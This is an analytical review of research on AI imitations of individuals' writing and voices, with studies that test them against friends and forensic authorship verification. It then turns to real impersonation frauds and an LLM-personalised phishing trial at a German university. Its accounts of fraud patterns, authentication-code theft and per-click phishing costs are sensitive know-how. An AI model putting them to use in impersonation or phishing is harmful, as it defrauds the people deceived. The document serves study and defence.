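Guo and colleagues also found that fine-tuning mattered more for everyday chat, and stored memories for questions about opinions. Adding retrieval to a fine-tuned model improved its ranking in 61 per cent of comparisons, so stored facts may help, although the Princeton pass rates couldn't show this. The evidence is modest because it comes from one source person and seven judges, who ranked single answers and never held a conversation.

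Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, came closer to ordinary deception by not telling participants that a machine was involved. The lead author made a replica of himself from 434,085 messages sent and received over about a decade, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The replica ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, with retrieval and no fine-tuning. In ten-minute chats, his friends talked to two partners at once and had to pick out the real author.

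In ten rounds, judges chose between the replica and another friend pretending to be the author, and they picked the replica seven times. In another twenty, they chose between the replica and the author himself, and again picked the replica seven times. Neither result is reliably different from chance, and the replica's true success rate against the author could be from about 18 to 57 per cent. The author was also answering two chats at once in those twenty rounds, which may have put him at a disadvantage. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 14 of the 20 friends reported no suspicion.

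Judges did little better when every player was human. In 30 rounds with other groups of friends, one friend imitated another, and the judge chose the right person in 17. Judges who chose wrongly were still 72 per cent confident on average. The rules made the task harder than it would be in real life, because they steered everyone towards set topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper roof, and barred unrelated personal questions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well a replica would handle questions about the past.

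Friends detected the author's replica mostly because it overdid his habits, much as Starbuck used semicolons more often than Debbie. They noticed too many emojis, the same greeting three times, and a catchphrase that appeared early in a conversation, though he usually saves it for the end. One friend called the replica incompetent and grew suspicious when it didn't push back. Another recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The replica received the same messages but didn't take up the subject. Wellyanto and colleagues found that it rarely used biographical details even when the archive contained them. All three studies with friends as judges used models from 2024, and a newer model might handle both style and memories better.

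The chats were also short. Brunet (2026) points out in *Identity from the Outside* that most evidence about how human these systems seem comes from brief exchanges. He conjectures that people close to the source person would notice more over months. A real person keeps changing in response to what happens to them, and a replica would have to change in the same way. Starbuck kept up his emails for more than two years, but he really was travelling, so he always had news to report.

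## Prompted imitations tested against authorship verification

Authorship verification is a statistical test of whether the same person wrote two texts, and it relies on measurements that few readers would think of making. Forensic linguists use it on disputed messages. Researchers have recently used it to test language models' imitations, mostly those produced by prompting with examples, the method that takes the least effort and the smallest writing sample. Most of these imitations fail, but the tests differ so much that passing one can mean something quite different from passing another.

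### How software measures the distance between two texts

As in retrieval, the software first converts each text into a list of numbers, called a vector. In older methods, each number is a count, such as how often the writer uses a comma or the word "of". Newer methods use a neural network, which developers train on pairs of texts until it produces similar vectors for texts by the same author and dissimilar vectors for texts by different authors. Several of these studies use LUAR, a network trained on Reddit posts. It turns each text into 512 numbers, none of which corresponds to a feature as simple as comma use.

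The usual measure of how far apart two vectors *a* and *b* lie is the cosine distance:

cosine distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

To get *a* · *b*, the software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The length ‖*a*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose a crude program counts only commas and exclamation marks. One email has 3 commas and 4 exclamation marks, and another has 4 and 3. The products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. An email with 5 commas and no exclamation marks would be 0.4 away from the first. Doubling every count in an email doesn't change its distance from the others, because the formula depends only on the proportions between the entries.

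A distance between two texts is hard to interpret without knowing what distances are normal. Gupta and Ishihara measured this with Amazon reviews of about 700 words each. They paired two reviews by each of 2,144 reviewers, made the same number of pairs from different reviewers, and repeated the draw ten times. With LUAR, the average distance was 0.1967 between reviews by the same author and 0.3713 between reviews by different authors. The threshold that best separated the two kinds of pair was 0.2648. When one random pair of each kind is compared, the same-author pair is closer about 96 per cent of the time.

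### The likelihood ratio

In court, a bare pass or fail would waste information. Distances of 0.26 and 0.05 both fall below the threshold, although the second is much stronger evidence. Forensic scientists therefore prefer a likelihood ratio, which Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, define for a disputed document in this way:

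likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the candidate wrote it) / P(evidence if the candidate did not write it)

Suppose 20 per cent of same-author pairs, but only 2 per cent of different-author pairs, have a distance close to the one in the case. The likelihood ratio is then 10, meaning the evidence is ten times as probable if the candidate wrote the document as if someone else did. The odds that the candidate wrote it also depend on everything else the court knows, so they aren't necessarily ten to one. Analysts usually give the logarithm of the ratio, which is positive when the evidence points to the candidate, negative when it points away, and near zero when it is inconclusive. The Princeton friends' verdict of "fake" had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9.

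DNA experts have long worked this way, while text analysts started recently. Their main difficulty is that a cosine distance is not a probability. Barlow and colleagues compare the problem to weather forecasting, where a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which she gave a 70 per cent chance. To calibrate a verification method, an analyst runs it on pairs of practice texts whose authors are known, sees how often each score is right, and corrects the scores to match. The practice texts should resemble those in the case, but they may be scarce for something like a threatening letter. Barlow and colleagues propose a correction that needs no practice texts. It beat the standard procedure in about 45 per cent of their tests, so it could help when suitable texts are hard to find.

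### Six models and 100 reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara then tested whether language models' imitations could fall below their threshold. They chose the 100 reviewers whose reviews were most alike. They gave a model three reviews by each reviewer, about 2,100 words in all, and asked it to review a product from a category that the three didn't cover. They repeated this with three other reviews by the same reviewer. They also tried two sets of instructions, one minimal and one that described which aspects of style to imitate and forbade copying. Six models current in January 2026 produced a total of 2,400 imitations.

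| Model | Average distance, minimal instructions | Average distance, detailed instructions | Passed as the same author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.3052 | 0.2955 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.3845 | 0.3695 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.4470 | 0.5323 | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.4484 | 0.4495 | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.4661 | 0.4505 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.4874 | 0.4797 | 0% |

On average, even Gemini's imitations missed the threshold. Claude's were about as far from the reviewer's writing as a stranger's review would be, and the other four models' were even further away. Detailed instructions made little difference except to Grok, whose imitations got worse.

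A deliberate imitation can resemble someone's writing less than a stranger's writing does, probably because the model has a strong style of its own, which was also the explanation suggested for GPT-4o's failure in the Panza study. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) measured this with 50 bloggers, using a similarity score equal to 1 minus the distance. Posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 against each other, and posts by two unrelated bloggers scored 0.626. When Qwen 3 32B, an open model from 2025, had seen five of a blogger's posts, its imitations scored 0.508, only 0.024 higher than without any samples (0.484). Its imitations of different bloggers scored 0.858 against one another. The software could still match the imitations made with samples to the blogger Qwen was meant to copy, so the samples had some effect, but far less than was needed.

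Gupta and Ishihara's selection of reviewers probably helped the models. For every model except DeepSeek, imitations were significantly closer to a reviewer's writing when that reviewer's samples were more alike, with correlations from about 0.37 to 0.66. Imitations were not reliably closer or further when the reviewer's style was more unusual. Some of the link with consistency may be arithmetic, since any text tends to be further on average from a scattered group of reviews than from a tight one. Still, the results suggest that people who write consistently are easier to copy, even if their style is ordinary.

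The threshold was also lenient. The six reviews chosen from each of these reviewers were only 0.1313 apart on average, so an analyst who knew this could reasonably have required a closer match.

### Copied sentences

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Gupta and Ishihara counted 743 exact sentence matches between the samples and the reviews Gemini wrote under the minimal instructions, or about seven per reviewer. When they compared one half of the reviewers' own reviews with the other half, they found 58 matches, or roughly one for every two reviewers. Telling Gemini not to copy reduced its count only to 690.

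Because the new review had to be about a different kind of product, Gemini tended to copy sentences that would suit almost anything, such as "happy with this purchase I would buy this again". It also adapted some sentences, changing "fitbit" to "the developers" in one reviewer's complaint about the difficulty of convincing Fitbit to add a feature. Gupta and Ishihara don't give a success rate that excludes the copied sentences, so it is unclear how much of the 32.5 per cent reflects an ability to imitate style.

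The other five models had the opposite fault, each producing fewer exact matches than the reviewers' own work did. GPT 5.2 produced two or three. People repeat favourite phrases, so an imitation that never repeats any misses part of the person's idiolect.

Copying may not be a drawback for a fraudster. If Ruth always ends her messages with the same line, her brother will probably take that line as a sign that she wrote the message. But an analyst who has the same samples as the imitator can find the duplicated sentences and compare their number with how often Ruth normally repeats herself.

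### When the subject passes for the style

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, report pass rates that seem to contradict all this. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. For each of 400 people, a model received five samples of the person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and had to recreate that text. Verification software then compared the result with the original. The researchers also gave four of the models only the summary.

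| Genre | Passed, with five samples | Passed, with no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blog posts | 17–21% | 8–10% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate a person's style in structured writing such as news and email but struggle with informal blogs and forums. The last column makes the claim about structured writing hard to accept. Models given no samples of a journalist's writing still passed as that journalist more than nine times in ten, so they can't have been imitating the journalist's style. The most likely explanation is that the imitation and the original covered the same story, and the software treated the shared subject as a sign of shared authorship. Most of the difference between genres was also present when the models had no samples.

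The samples helped, adding about 11 percentage points for emails and 7 to 11 for blogs. In a harder test, other software was used to identify the author from among 150 email writers. The right person was among its first five choices for 27 to 29 per cent of the emails written without samples and 56 to 62 per cent of those written with five sample emails. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten changed the results very little.

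The choice of samples mattered more. In a follow-up with three of the models, Wang and colleagues used five sample emails on the same subject as the one to be written. The right person ranked in the top five in 36 per cent of cases, compared with 69 per cent when the sample emails were picked at random. They suspect that emails on one subject show too little of a person's range. If so, a single stolen thread about an invoice is a poorer sample than its length suggests.

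### Emails, texts and tweets with the subject held constant

To keep subject matter from affecting the results, Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite one text per genre in the style of many different people. The model imitated 76 Enron email writers, 46 people who had donated text messages and chats, and 60 Twitter users. Zeng and Nini tried four ways of prompting, from a one-sentence request to a procedure in which the model drafted several versions and voted on the best. They then tested the imitations with six verification methods and converted the scores into calibrated likelihood ratios.

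Most of the logarithms were negative in all three genres, so the evidence usually favored a different author from the person imitated. The elaborate prompts did no better than the simple one. The methods rejected tweets most firmly and emails least firmly. Wang and colleagues likewise reported that emails are easier to imitate than informal writing. One of the six methods, AdHominem, mostly gave logarithms near zero, which are weak evidence either way.

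Some methods rejected the imitations more often than genuine writing by the wrong person. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69 per cent higher for GPT-4o's imitations than for genuine emails by the wrong author. Since a rate can't exceed 100 per cent, LUAR must have rejected at most 59 per cent of those genuine emails, so it was poor at telling Enron's employees apart, though much better at detecting GPT-4o's imitations.

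Zeng and Nini looked for the reason in the wording. GPT-4o used a wider variety of words than the people it imitated, and its texts compressed less, which means they contained less repetition. A method that looks for a person's recurring phrases therefore won't find enough of them. LUAR may also have been reacting to a general machine-like quality rather than to the absence of one person's habits. In Gupta and Ishihara's count, every model but Gemini also repeated fewer sentences than the human reviewers did.

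In *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, Jemama and Kumar (2025) tested five models from the Llama, Qwen and Mixtral families on academic essays. When a model had to continue a text that the author had begun, their verification method matched the result to the author 99.9 per cent of the time. Yet the matched texts were more predictable than human writing, with an average perplexity of 15.2, against 29.5 for the human essays. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a language model would be choosing among at each step. A predictable text can still have a varied vocabulary, because it can use many different words and put the expected one in each place. The essay form may explain much of the 99.9 per cent match rate, because essays leave less room for personal habits than text messages do.

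More strategic attacks on verification software have succeeded more often than simple prompting, as Gupta and Ishihara note.

### Whether newer models do better

Stronger models have since replaced the ones that produced these results, and there are signs of improvement. In *Unveiling Identity Deception in Cybercrime*, Thompson and Ishihara (2025) asked ChatGPT to imitate 50 Amazon reviewers. Version 4 was only modestly better than version 3.5, and both kept reusing the same few expressions.

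Later models did better on a different set of texts. For *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people wrote personal pieces such as wedding vows and apologies. They wrote some alone and produced others by editing a draft from o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, until it sounded like them. In *Beating the Style Detector*, Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026) then gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 one of the pieces each person had written alone and asked for new pieces in the same style. The researchers compared all these texts with another piece the person had written alone.

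On LUAR's similarity scale, o4-mini's drafts averaged 0.498 and the participants' edited versions averaged 0.546. Claude's imitations scored 0.643 and GPT-5.5's scored 0.649, while two pieces by the same person averaged 0.701. With one short sample, the newer models therefore covered about three quarters of the distance between a generic draft and the person's own writing. Their imitations were also closer to that writing than the participants' edited versions, although the participants started from o4-mini's draft and the models wrote from scratch.

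It is unclear how many of these imitations would pass a verification test. Maier and colleagues give no average score for two unrelated people, so a score of 0.649 is hard to interpret. Gupta and Ishihara's threshold doesn't help. The average pair of texts by one participant has a similarity of 0.701, or a distance of 0.299, which that threshold would count as the work of two authors. The distances are probably larger because the participants' texts were much shorter than the Amazon reviews and covered very different occasions. Such differences are why analysts have to calibrate on texts like those in the case. Still, if Gupta and Ishihara's experiment were repeated today, the models would probably do better than they did in January 2026.

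### Why a friend may accept what the software rejects

Authorship verification software examines different features of a text than a friend of the writer would. Before testing, Zeng and Nini removed greetings and sign-offs from the emails and emojis from the text messages and tweets. For half of their methods, they also replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with part-of-speech labels, leaving words like "of" and "but" in place. This keeps the software from attributing two texts to the same author because they share a subject. Together, these steps also remove most of what a friend would go by, including nicknames, jokes and emojis. An imitation can get all of those right and still use "of" and "but" in the wrong proportions.

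People may not notice a machine's style even in text that is meant to be their own. Baumler and colleagues' participants rated their edited drafts as being as representative of their personal style as the pieces they had written alone. By LUAR's measure, the edited drafts were still closer to AI writing than to the participants' unaided writing. Across all the texts, the correlation between people's ratings and LUAR's scores was only 0.24, out of a maximum of 1.

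Verification is of little use to the recipient during a fraud, because she has only one message, is in a hurry and won't collect 2,000 words of her manager's writing for comparison. The message may also be too short to test. Sawant found that LUAR ranked a same-author pair above a different-author pair 76 per cent of the time when it compared single blog posts, which averaged about 200 words, and 96 per cent of the time with five posts on each side. A text message of a dozen words would provide far less text to compare.

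A court has time to examine disputed writing, which may run to years of emails, as it did in the Starbuck case. If someone sends an employer a rude resignation letter in an employee's name, a strongly negative verification result could help show that the employee didn't write it, but it may be less useful for identifying who did. Starbuck's emails pointed to him because he used semicolons in them as he did in his own writing. If he had asked a chatbot to write in Debbie's style, the emails might have shown the chatbot's habits instead of his.

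Courts will therefore need to ask which alternative the analyst tested. A likelihood ratio that weighs "she wrote it" against "some other person wrote it" doesn't directly address the possibility that a model wrote it from her old emails. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) observes that forensic linguists increasingly have to say whether a particular model produced a text. Gupta and Ishihara's data suggest they often could. Software that sorted the reviews into seven groups, one for each model and one for people, classified about 87 per cent of them correctly, and more than 95 per cent of the human ones. Gemini's were the hardest to place, and the software most often mistook them for human. Some of the clues look fragile, however. Several contractions appear twice in the list of most telling words, presumably because the software counted straight and curly apostrophes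 as different characters, a difference that has more to do with typing software than with anyone's style.

If Ruth did write to her brother herself but started from an AI draft, as Baumler and colleagues' participants did, her message might also fail the test. As more people write that way, a mismatch with someone's older, unaided writing will become weaker evidence of an impostor.

### Sample sizes across the studies

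The statistical tests were mostly run on imitations prompted from a few texts, while people who knew the source person judged replicas fine-tuned on anything from 75 emails to a decade of messages. The experiments therefore don't quite show that software is a stricter judge than a friend. When participants in Shi and colleagues' study judged replicas prompted with a single conversation, they rejected most of those too. None of these studies used forensic verification to test a fine-tuned imitation of a private individual, which is the test that would matter most in a case where the suspect had the victim's whole archive.

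| Study | Sample from each person | Method and models | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | One short text | Prompting; GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | Statistical | Similarity 0.649 and 0.643 (same person 0.701) |
| Gupta and Ishihara | Three reviews, about 2,100 words | Prompting; six models current in January 2026 | Statistical | 32.5% passed for Gemini 3 Pro, 0–2.5% for the others |
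| Sawant | Five blog posts | Prompting; Qwen 3 32B | Statistical | Similarity 0.508 (unrelated people 0.626) |
| Wang and colleagues | Five texts | Prompting; six models from 2024–25 | Statistical | 95–97% passed for news and email, 50–66% for Reddit, 17–21% for blogs |
| Zeng and Nini | About 2,000 words, for tweets | Prompting; GPT-4o | Statistical | Mostly rejected |
| Shi and colleagues | One conversation of 15–38 messages | Prompting with a memory; GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Acquaintances | 5–25% passed |
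| Nicolicioiu and colleagues | 75 emails | Fine-tuning; Llama-3-8B | Acquaintances | 68% judged credible (real emails 76%) |
| Shi and colleagues | 500 to about 13,000 replies | Fine-tuning, mostly with a memory; Llama-3.1-8B | Acquaintances | 25–44% passed (real people 71%) |
| Guo and colleagues | About 72,700 messages, one person | Five replicas, some fine-tuned; Qwen2.5-7B | Friends | Real answer ranked first more often than any one imitation |
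| Wellyanto and colleagues | 434,085 messages sent and received, one person | Prompting with retrieval; Gemini 1.5 Pro | Friends | Replica chosen over the real author in 7 of 20 rounds |

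## Fraud in a trusted person's name

The friends and the software in those tests only had to decide who had written something. A fraudster also needs the recipient to act, by sending money, giving up a code or opening a link. In 2025 someone posing as the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, contacted several senior politicians and, as far as anyone has disclosed, got nothing from them, but people posing as company executives and lawyers have taken millions.

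### The false Marco Rubio

In mid-June 2025 somebody opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with a display name that looked like a government email address, marco.rubio@state.gov. Signal users type in their own display names. The impostor contacted at least five people outside the State Department: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them got voicemails on Signal, and one got a text suggesting that they talk there. CBS News reported these details in *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, citing a cable that the department sent to all its embassies and consulates. According to the cable, the impostor probably hoped to use AI-generated text and voice messages to gain access to information or accounts.

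An unnamed senior official called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated", according to *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025). A second official said the department still thought it prudent to warn its staff and foreign governments.

The trade publication eWeek gave a more alarming account in *Fake Marco Rubio, Real Security Threat*, reporting that the impostor copied Rubio's writing style as well as his voice and that some recipients believed the messages at first. Neither claim appears in what CBS News and Lee reported from the cable. Both claims could be true, since a recipient could believe a voicemail at first and still give nothing away. But officials declined to disclose the messages, so outsiders can't compare them with Rubio's own writing.

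The published accounts also leave out who the impostor was, which recordings the voice came from, how investigators knew that AI had produced the messages, and whether any of the five people replied. A sample of Rubio's voice would have been easy to find, because he has given speeches and interviews for years.

The same cable described an unrelated campaign that needed no sample. From April 2025, Russia-linked hackers posed as a State Department official who didn't exist. They invited scholars, activists, journalists and former officials to a meeting and tried to get them to connect an outside application to their Gmail accounts, which would almost certainly have given the hackers lasting access to their mail.

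### From a first message to an account

Rubio's impostor was one of many. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people posing as senior US officials had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages since April, mostly to other officials and their contacts. Its December notice, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), traced such activity back to at least 2023 and reported that the targets now included officials' relatives and personal acquaintances.

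The impostor usually starts with an ordinary text message about a subject the recipient knows, and almost immediately suggests moving to an encrypted app. There the conversation may turn to trade policy, a meeting with the president or a seat on a company's board. Eventually the impostor asks for something, such as a copy of a passport, a transfer to a foreign bank or an introduction to someone the recipient knows.

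Some ask for an authentication code, the short number that a service sends to confirm a login. With this code, the impostor can sync their own device with the recipient's contact list. Everyone on that list is a possible next target, and the impostor now knows someone those people trust. One successful fraud can therefore supply the personal knowledge for the next. If the impostor takes over the whole account, they can also send the next messages from it.

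Style can't matter much in the opening text message, because a one-line request to talk on Signal shows almost nothing of a person's distinctive way of writing. The chat that follows would show more, but by then the recipient may have stopped wondering who is writing.

A case from 2026 suggests that a recipient may not know what style to expect. In August, Politico reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had exchanged messages with someone he thought was Susie Wiles, Donald Trump's chief of staff. He later became suspicious and broke off contact, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official* (2026). Burnham had been in office less than a month, so he had probably seen few messages from the real Wiles. Nothing in the report indicates that the impostor used AI, and Burnham's office declined to comment.

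Wiles had been a target before. Lee recounts that in 2025, elected officials and executives received texts and calls from someone who seemed to have the contacts from her personal phone. Some of them heard a voice like hers, although the calls didn't come from her number.

Other fraudsters get the same kind of access without posing as any real person. In early 2026, some used a Signal profile called "Signal Support" to tell German politicians, officials and journalists that their accounts were at risk and ask them for a code and PIN. Bernhard (2026), in *Signal Phishing Attack*, names a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service among the victims. People who would question a strange message from a colleague may still obey a technical notice, and the fraudster does not have to imitate anyone's writing style to produce one.

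### How well listeners recognise a voice clone

The recipient of a voicemail can judge the voice as well as the words. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested how well people judge voices, using clones of 220 Americans made with a commercial service from ElevenLabs. The service needed only each speaker's recorded responses to two prompts. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote. A magician had made the fake voice with ElevenLabs technology for a fee of $150.

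In the first test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers didn't tell them that some voices were artificial, and made the task harder by pairing each speaker with another whose voice was similar.

| Pair of clips | Median share of pairs that listeners attributed to one person |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of the same speaker | 100% |
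| A real clip and a clone of the same speaker | 83.3% |
| Real clips of two different speakers | 11.1% |

The clones were good but not perfect. About 59 per cent of listeners accepted every pair of real recordings from the same speaker, while only 27 per cent accepted every pair that included a clone.

Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and had to say whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4 per cent of the real clips and 60.8 per cent of the clones, where guessing would have given 50. They were therefore about 1.9 times as likely to call a clone fake as to call a real voice fake (60.8 against 32.6 per cent), almost the same ratio as for the Princeton students who chatted with replicas of their friends. A listener's suspicion is again enough reason to call back, but only weak evidence that the voice is cloned.

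Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 new participants, median accuracy was about 57 per cent for scripted clips and 77 per cent for unscripted ones, although the researchers couldn't separate the effect of spontaneity from that of length. They suggest asking a caller open-ended questions. This doesn't help with voicemails like those from the Rubio impersonator, which are usually short and give the listener no chance to ask questions.

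These listeners were paying full attention to the voice, so a busy person who takes a call at work might do worse. But the listeners had never met the speakers, and a foreign minister who has met Rubio may notice things that a stranger would miss. The study can't show how much familiarity helps.

Later studies also suggest that people can't reliably detect cloned voices by listening. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners tended to label clones as human even though the researchers had made the clones cheaply from a limited amount of audio. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech but didn't help them tell it from real speech.

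### A second impostor to confirm the first

A careful employee who gets an odd request from the chief executive will want to check it with someone, so some fraudsters also provide a person to confirm it.

In November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people over a scheme that allegedly ran from July 2024 to February 2026. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, the three told employees about a confidential transaction and used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice or image on calls. The fake executive then allegedly referred the employee to lawyers at a large international firm, whom the group also impersonated, and the employee received instructions to wire money.

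Prosecutors put the total loss at more than $129 million. The six victims that ABC News describes, which include two hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company, lost about $32 million of that, in amounts ranging from $2.7 million to $11.6 million each. The three defendants were awaiting extradition when prosecutors announced the charges, and no court has tested the allegations.

Fraudsters used a similar pair of roles against the Italian bank Fideuram. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026) reported transfers of $108 million after they used a false WhatsApp identity and a lawyer's cloned voice. About €36 million remained unrecovered.

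The second impostor may need less skill than the first. An employee who has heard the chief executive speak can compare the voice with what they remember, but they may never have spoken to the outside lawyer, so the second impostor only has to sound like a lawyer. A clone of the lawyer's voice would help mainly if the employee looked up a recording or asked someone who knew the lawyer to listen. The reports show why a second opinion gives no protection if the caller chooses who gives it, but they don't include how closely any of the voices matched the real ones.

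### Tailored emails at a German university

Calls like these take planning, and a mistake can lose the fraudster a large payment. Email fraud usually relies instead on thousands of messages that cost little to send, most of which fail. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran the largest trial in which language models tailored such messages to each recipient, as part of the regular phishing-awareness training at the Technical University of Braunschweig, with 7,741 employees on their list. They presented it in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026.

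For 4,010 of those employees, a web search for their email address turned up public information. Language models condensed the results into a short profile, picked a suitable sender from a list of invented ones, and wrote an email on a subject likely to interest that person. These were small open models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Phi families, released in late 2024 and early 2025. A researcher with expertise in phishing also wrote 100 emails by hand, with five minutes to research and two to write each one. Everyone else got a generic message, either a password-reset template written by people or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

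| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by small models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Tailored by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The two generic messages together drew clicks from 3.9 per cent of recipients. Czybik and colleagues calculated that rate from the number of emails delivered, but they calculated the 10.0 per cent from the number sent. For a fair comparison, the 10.0 per cent should also be calculated from deliveries, which raises it to 10.4 per cent.

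A bigger problem is that the tailored and generic emails went to different kinds of employees. Czybik and colleagues write that tailoring by language model "almost triples the click rate", by a factor of 2.74. That number matches the click rate for all the tailored emails, including the handwritten ones, divided by the rate for all the generic ones. Most people in the generic groups were employees about whom the search had found nothing, and they clicked less often. They may have included more people on leave or with unused accounts. The researchers also sent generic messages to 600 randomly chosen employees who did have public information. Of the 547 whose messages arrived, 32 clicked, or 5.9 per cent. Compared with that group, employees who received model-tailored emails clicked about 1.8 times as often, and the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.5. BIFOLD's *AI Goes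 Phishing*, a press release from the Berlin research institute involved, gives 2.4 in the text and "three times" above it.

The handwritten emails did best by a wide margin, but one expert wrote them all, and with only 99 deliveries the true rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 34 per cent. Czybik and colleagues treat the expert's rate as an upper bound for better models. A newer model might exceed it, because the expert had only seven minutes per person and the model could read far more than five web pages in that time.

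More information about a recipient didn't make the models' emails more effective. When the researchers split the employees into three groups by profile length, the click rate was 12.7 per cent for the shortest profiles, 12.1 per cent for the middle ones and 6.3 per cent for the longest. The researchers think that the models paraphrased long profiles so much that the personal details became vague. The evidence for this is weak, because the median share of profile words that appeared in the email was 17 per cent for the longest profiles and 18 per cent for the others. Alternatively, people with a large public presence may get more unsolicited invitations and ignore more of them, though they clicked on generic messages only slightly less than the others did. A few facts from a staff page were enough to get the full benefit of tailoring.

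Employees knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably kept the rates down. In the smaller trial with 101 people mentioned earlier, 54 per cent clicked on automated messages. The Braunschweig researchers had arranged for their emails to bypass the spam filter, but this mattered little, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 when they exposed it to the attack. They recorded only clicks, not whether anyone would have entered a password.

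Every email in the trial came from an invented person at an outside organisation, such as a conference or a training programme. The models had no sample of anyone's writing to imitate, and none of the emails copied a known person's style. The researchers tailored each message to its recipient, whereas Panza imitates the sender's writing style. They never sent an email like the example that opens BIFOLD's press release, which comes from a colleague and has a familiar tone.

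### The cost of a click

Czybik and colleagues spent $20 on web searches and estimate that renting the graphics processor for about 50 hours would have cost $100. That makes $120 for 4,010 emails, or $0.03 each. But in their introduction they give a budget of $150 for the 3,310 people who received the models' emails, or about $0.045 each, and they don't explain the difference. The number of people can't account for it, because 3,310 emails at $0.03 each would cost about $99.

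Dividing by the 330 clicks gives a cost per click:

| Cost figure | Total | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|
| $0.03 for each of 3,310 emails | $99 | $0.30 |
| Full cost of generating 4,010 emails | $120 | $0.36 |
| Budget given in the introduction | $150 | $0.45 |

The discrepancy makes little practical difference, since a click costs less than 50 cents by any of these figures. The figures exclude the labour of building the system and the cost of setting up the senders' web addresses, but a criminal could spread those costs over many campaigns.

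The handwritten emails took 11 hours and 40 minutes and produced 24 clicks. That is about 29 minutes of work per click, or roughly $15 at a wage of $30 an hour. A fraudster who needs one particular finance director to respond would still do better to write by hand, but the models are far cheaper for one who would accept a response from any of several thousand employees.

Generic messages cost even less, since the same text can go to everyone. Tailoring is worth the extra cost when the fraudster can't send more generic messages, for example because an organisation has a limited number of employees or because many identical emails would alert its security staff.

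### What naming a colleague adds

*Engineered Persuasion* comes closer to testing the effect of a familiar name. Its 180 participants, all working adults in the United States, gave their job title and duties, a colleague's first name and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote up to eight phishing emails for each participant, at four levels of personalization that used progressively more of this information. The participants knew the emails were simulated and said how they would respond.

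When an email could mention only their workplace, participants said they would open the link in 31.9 per cent of cases. The figure was 36.4 per cent when the email could also mention their name and job title, and 36.3 per cent when it could add their duties, but neither is clearly different from 31.9 per cent. Adding a colleague and a shared project raised the figure to 43.0 per cent, which is clearly higher than with the workplace alone.

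At that fullest level, 300 of the 358 emails came from a named stranger who mentioned the colleague. As described earlier, participants would have clicked on 47 per cent of these. The published percentages imply that they would have clicked on only 12 of the other 58, or about 21 per cent. GPT-4o had the same information for all 358, so the amount of information can't explain the gap. But the model chose which emails would mention the colleague and who would appear to send them, so the 58 may have differed in other ways too. For instance, they may have come from a department and asked for something less believable. The gap is a good reason to run a proper experiment on mentioning a colleague, but it doesn't yet show that the mention led to more clicks.

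None of the emails was sent in the colleague's name. A stranger who mentions a mutual acquaintance gains some of the trust placed in that person without sounding like them, so this study can't show what copying the colleague's style would add. The other evidence can't show this either, because the Braunschweig senders were strangers, the Rubio impostor's messages haven't been made public, and nobody has published a comparison of the corporate impostors' messages with those of the real executives.

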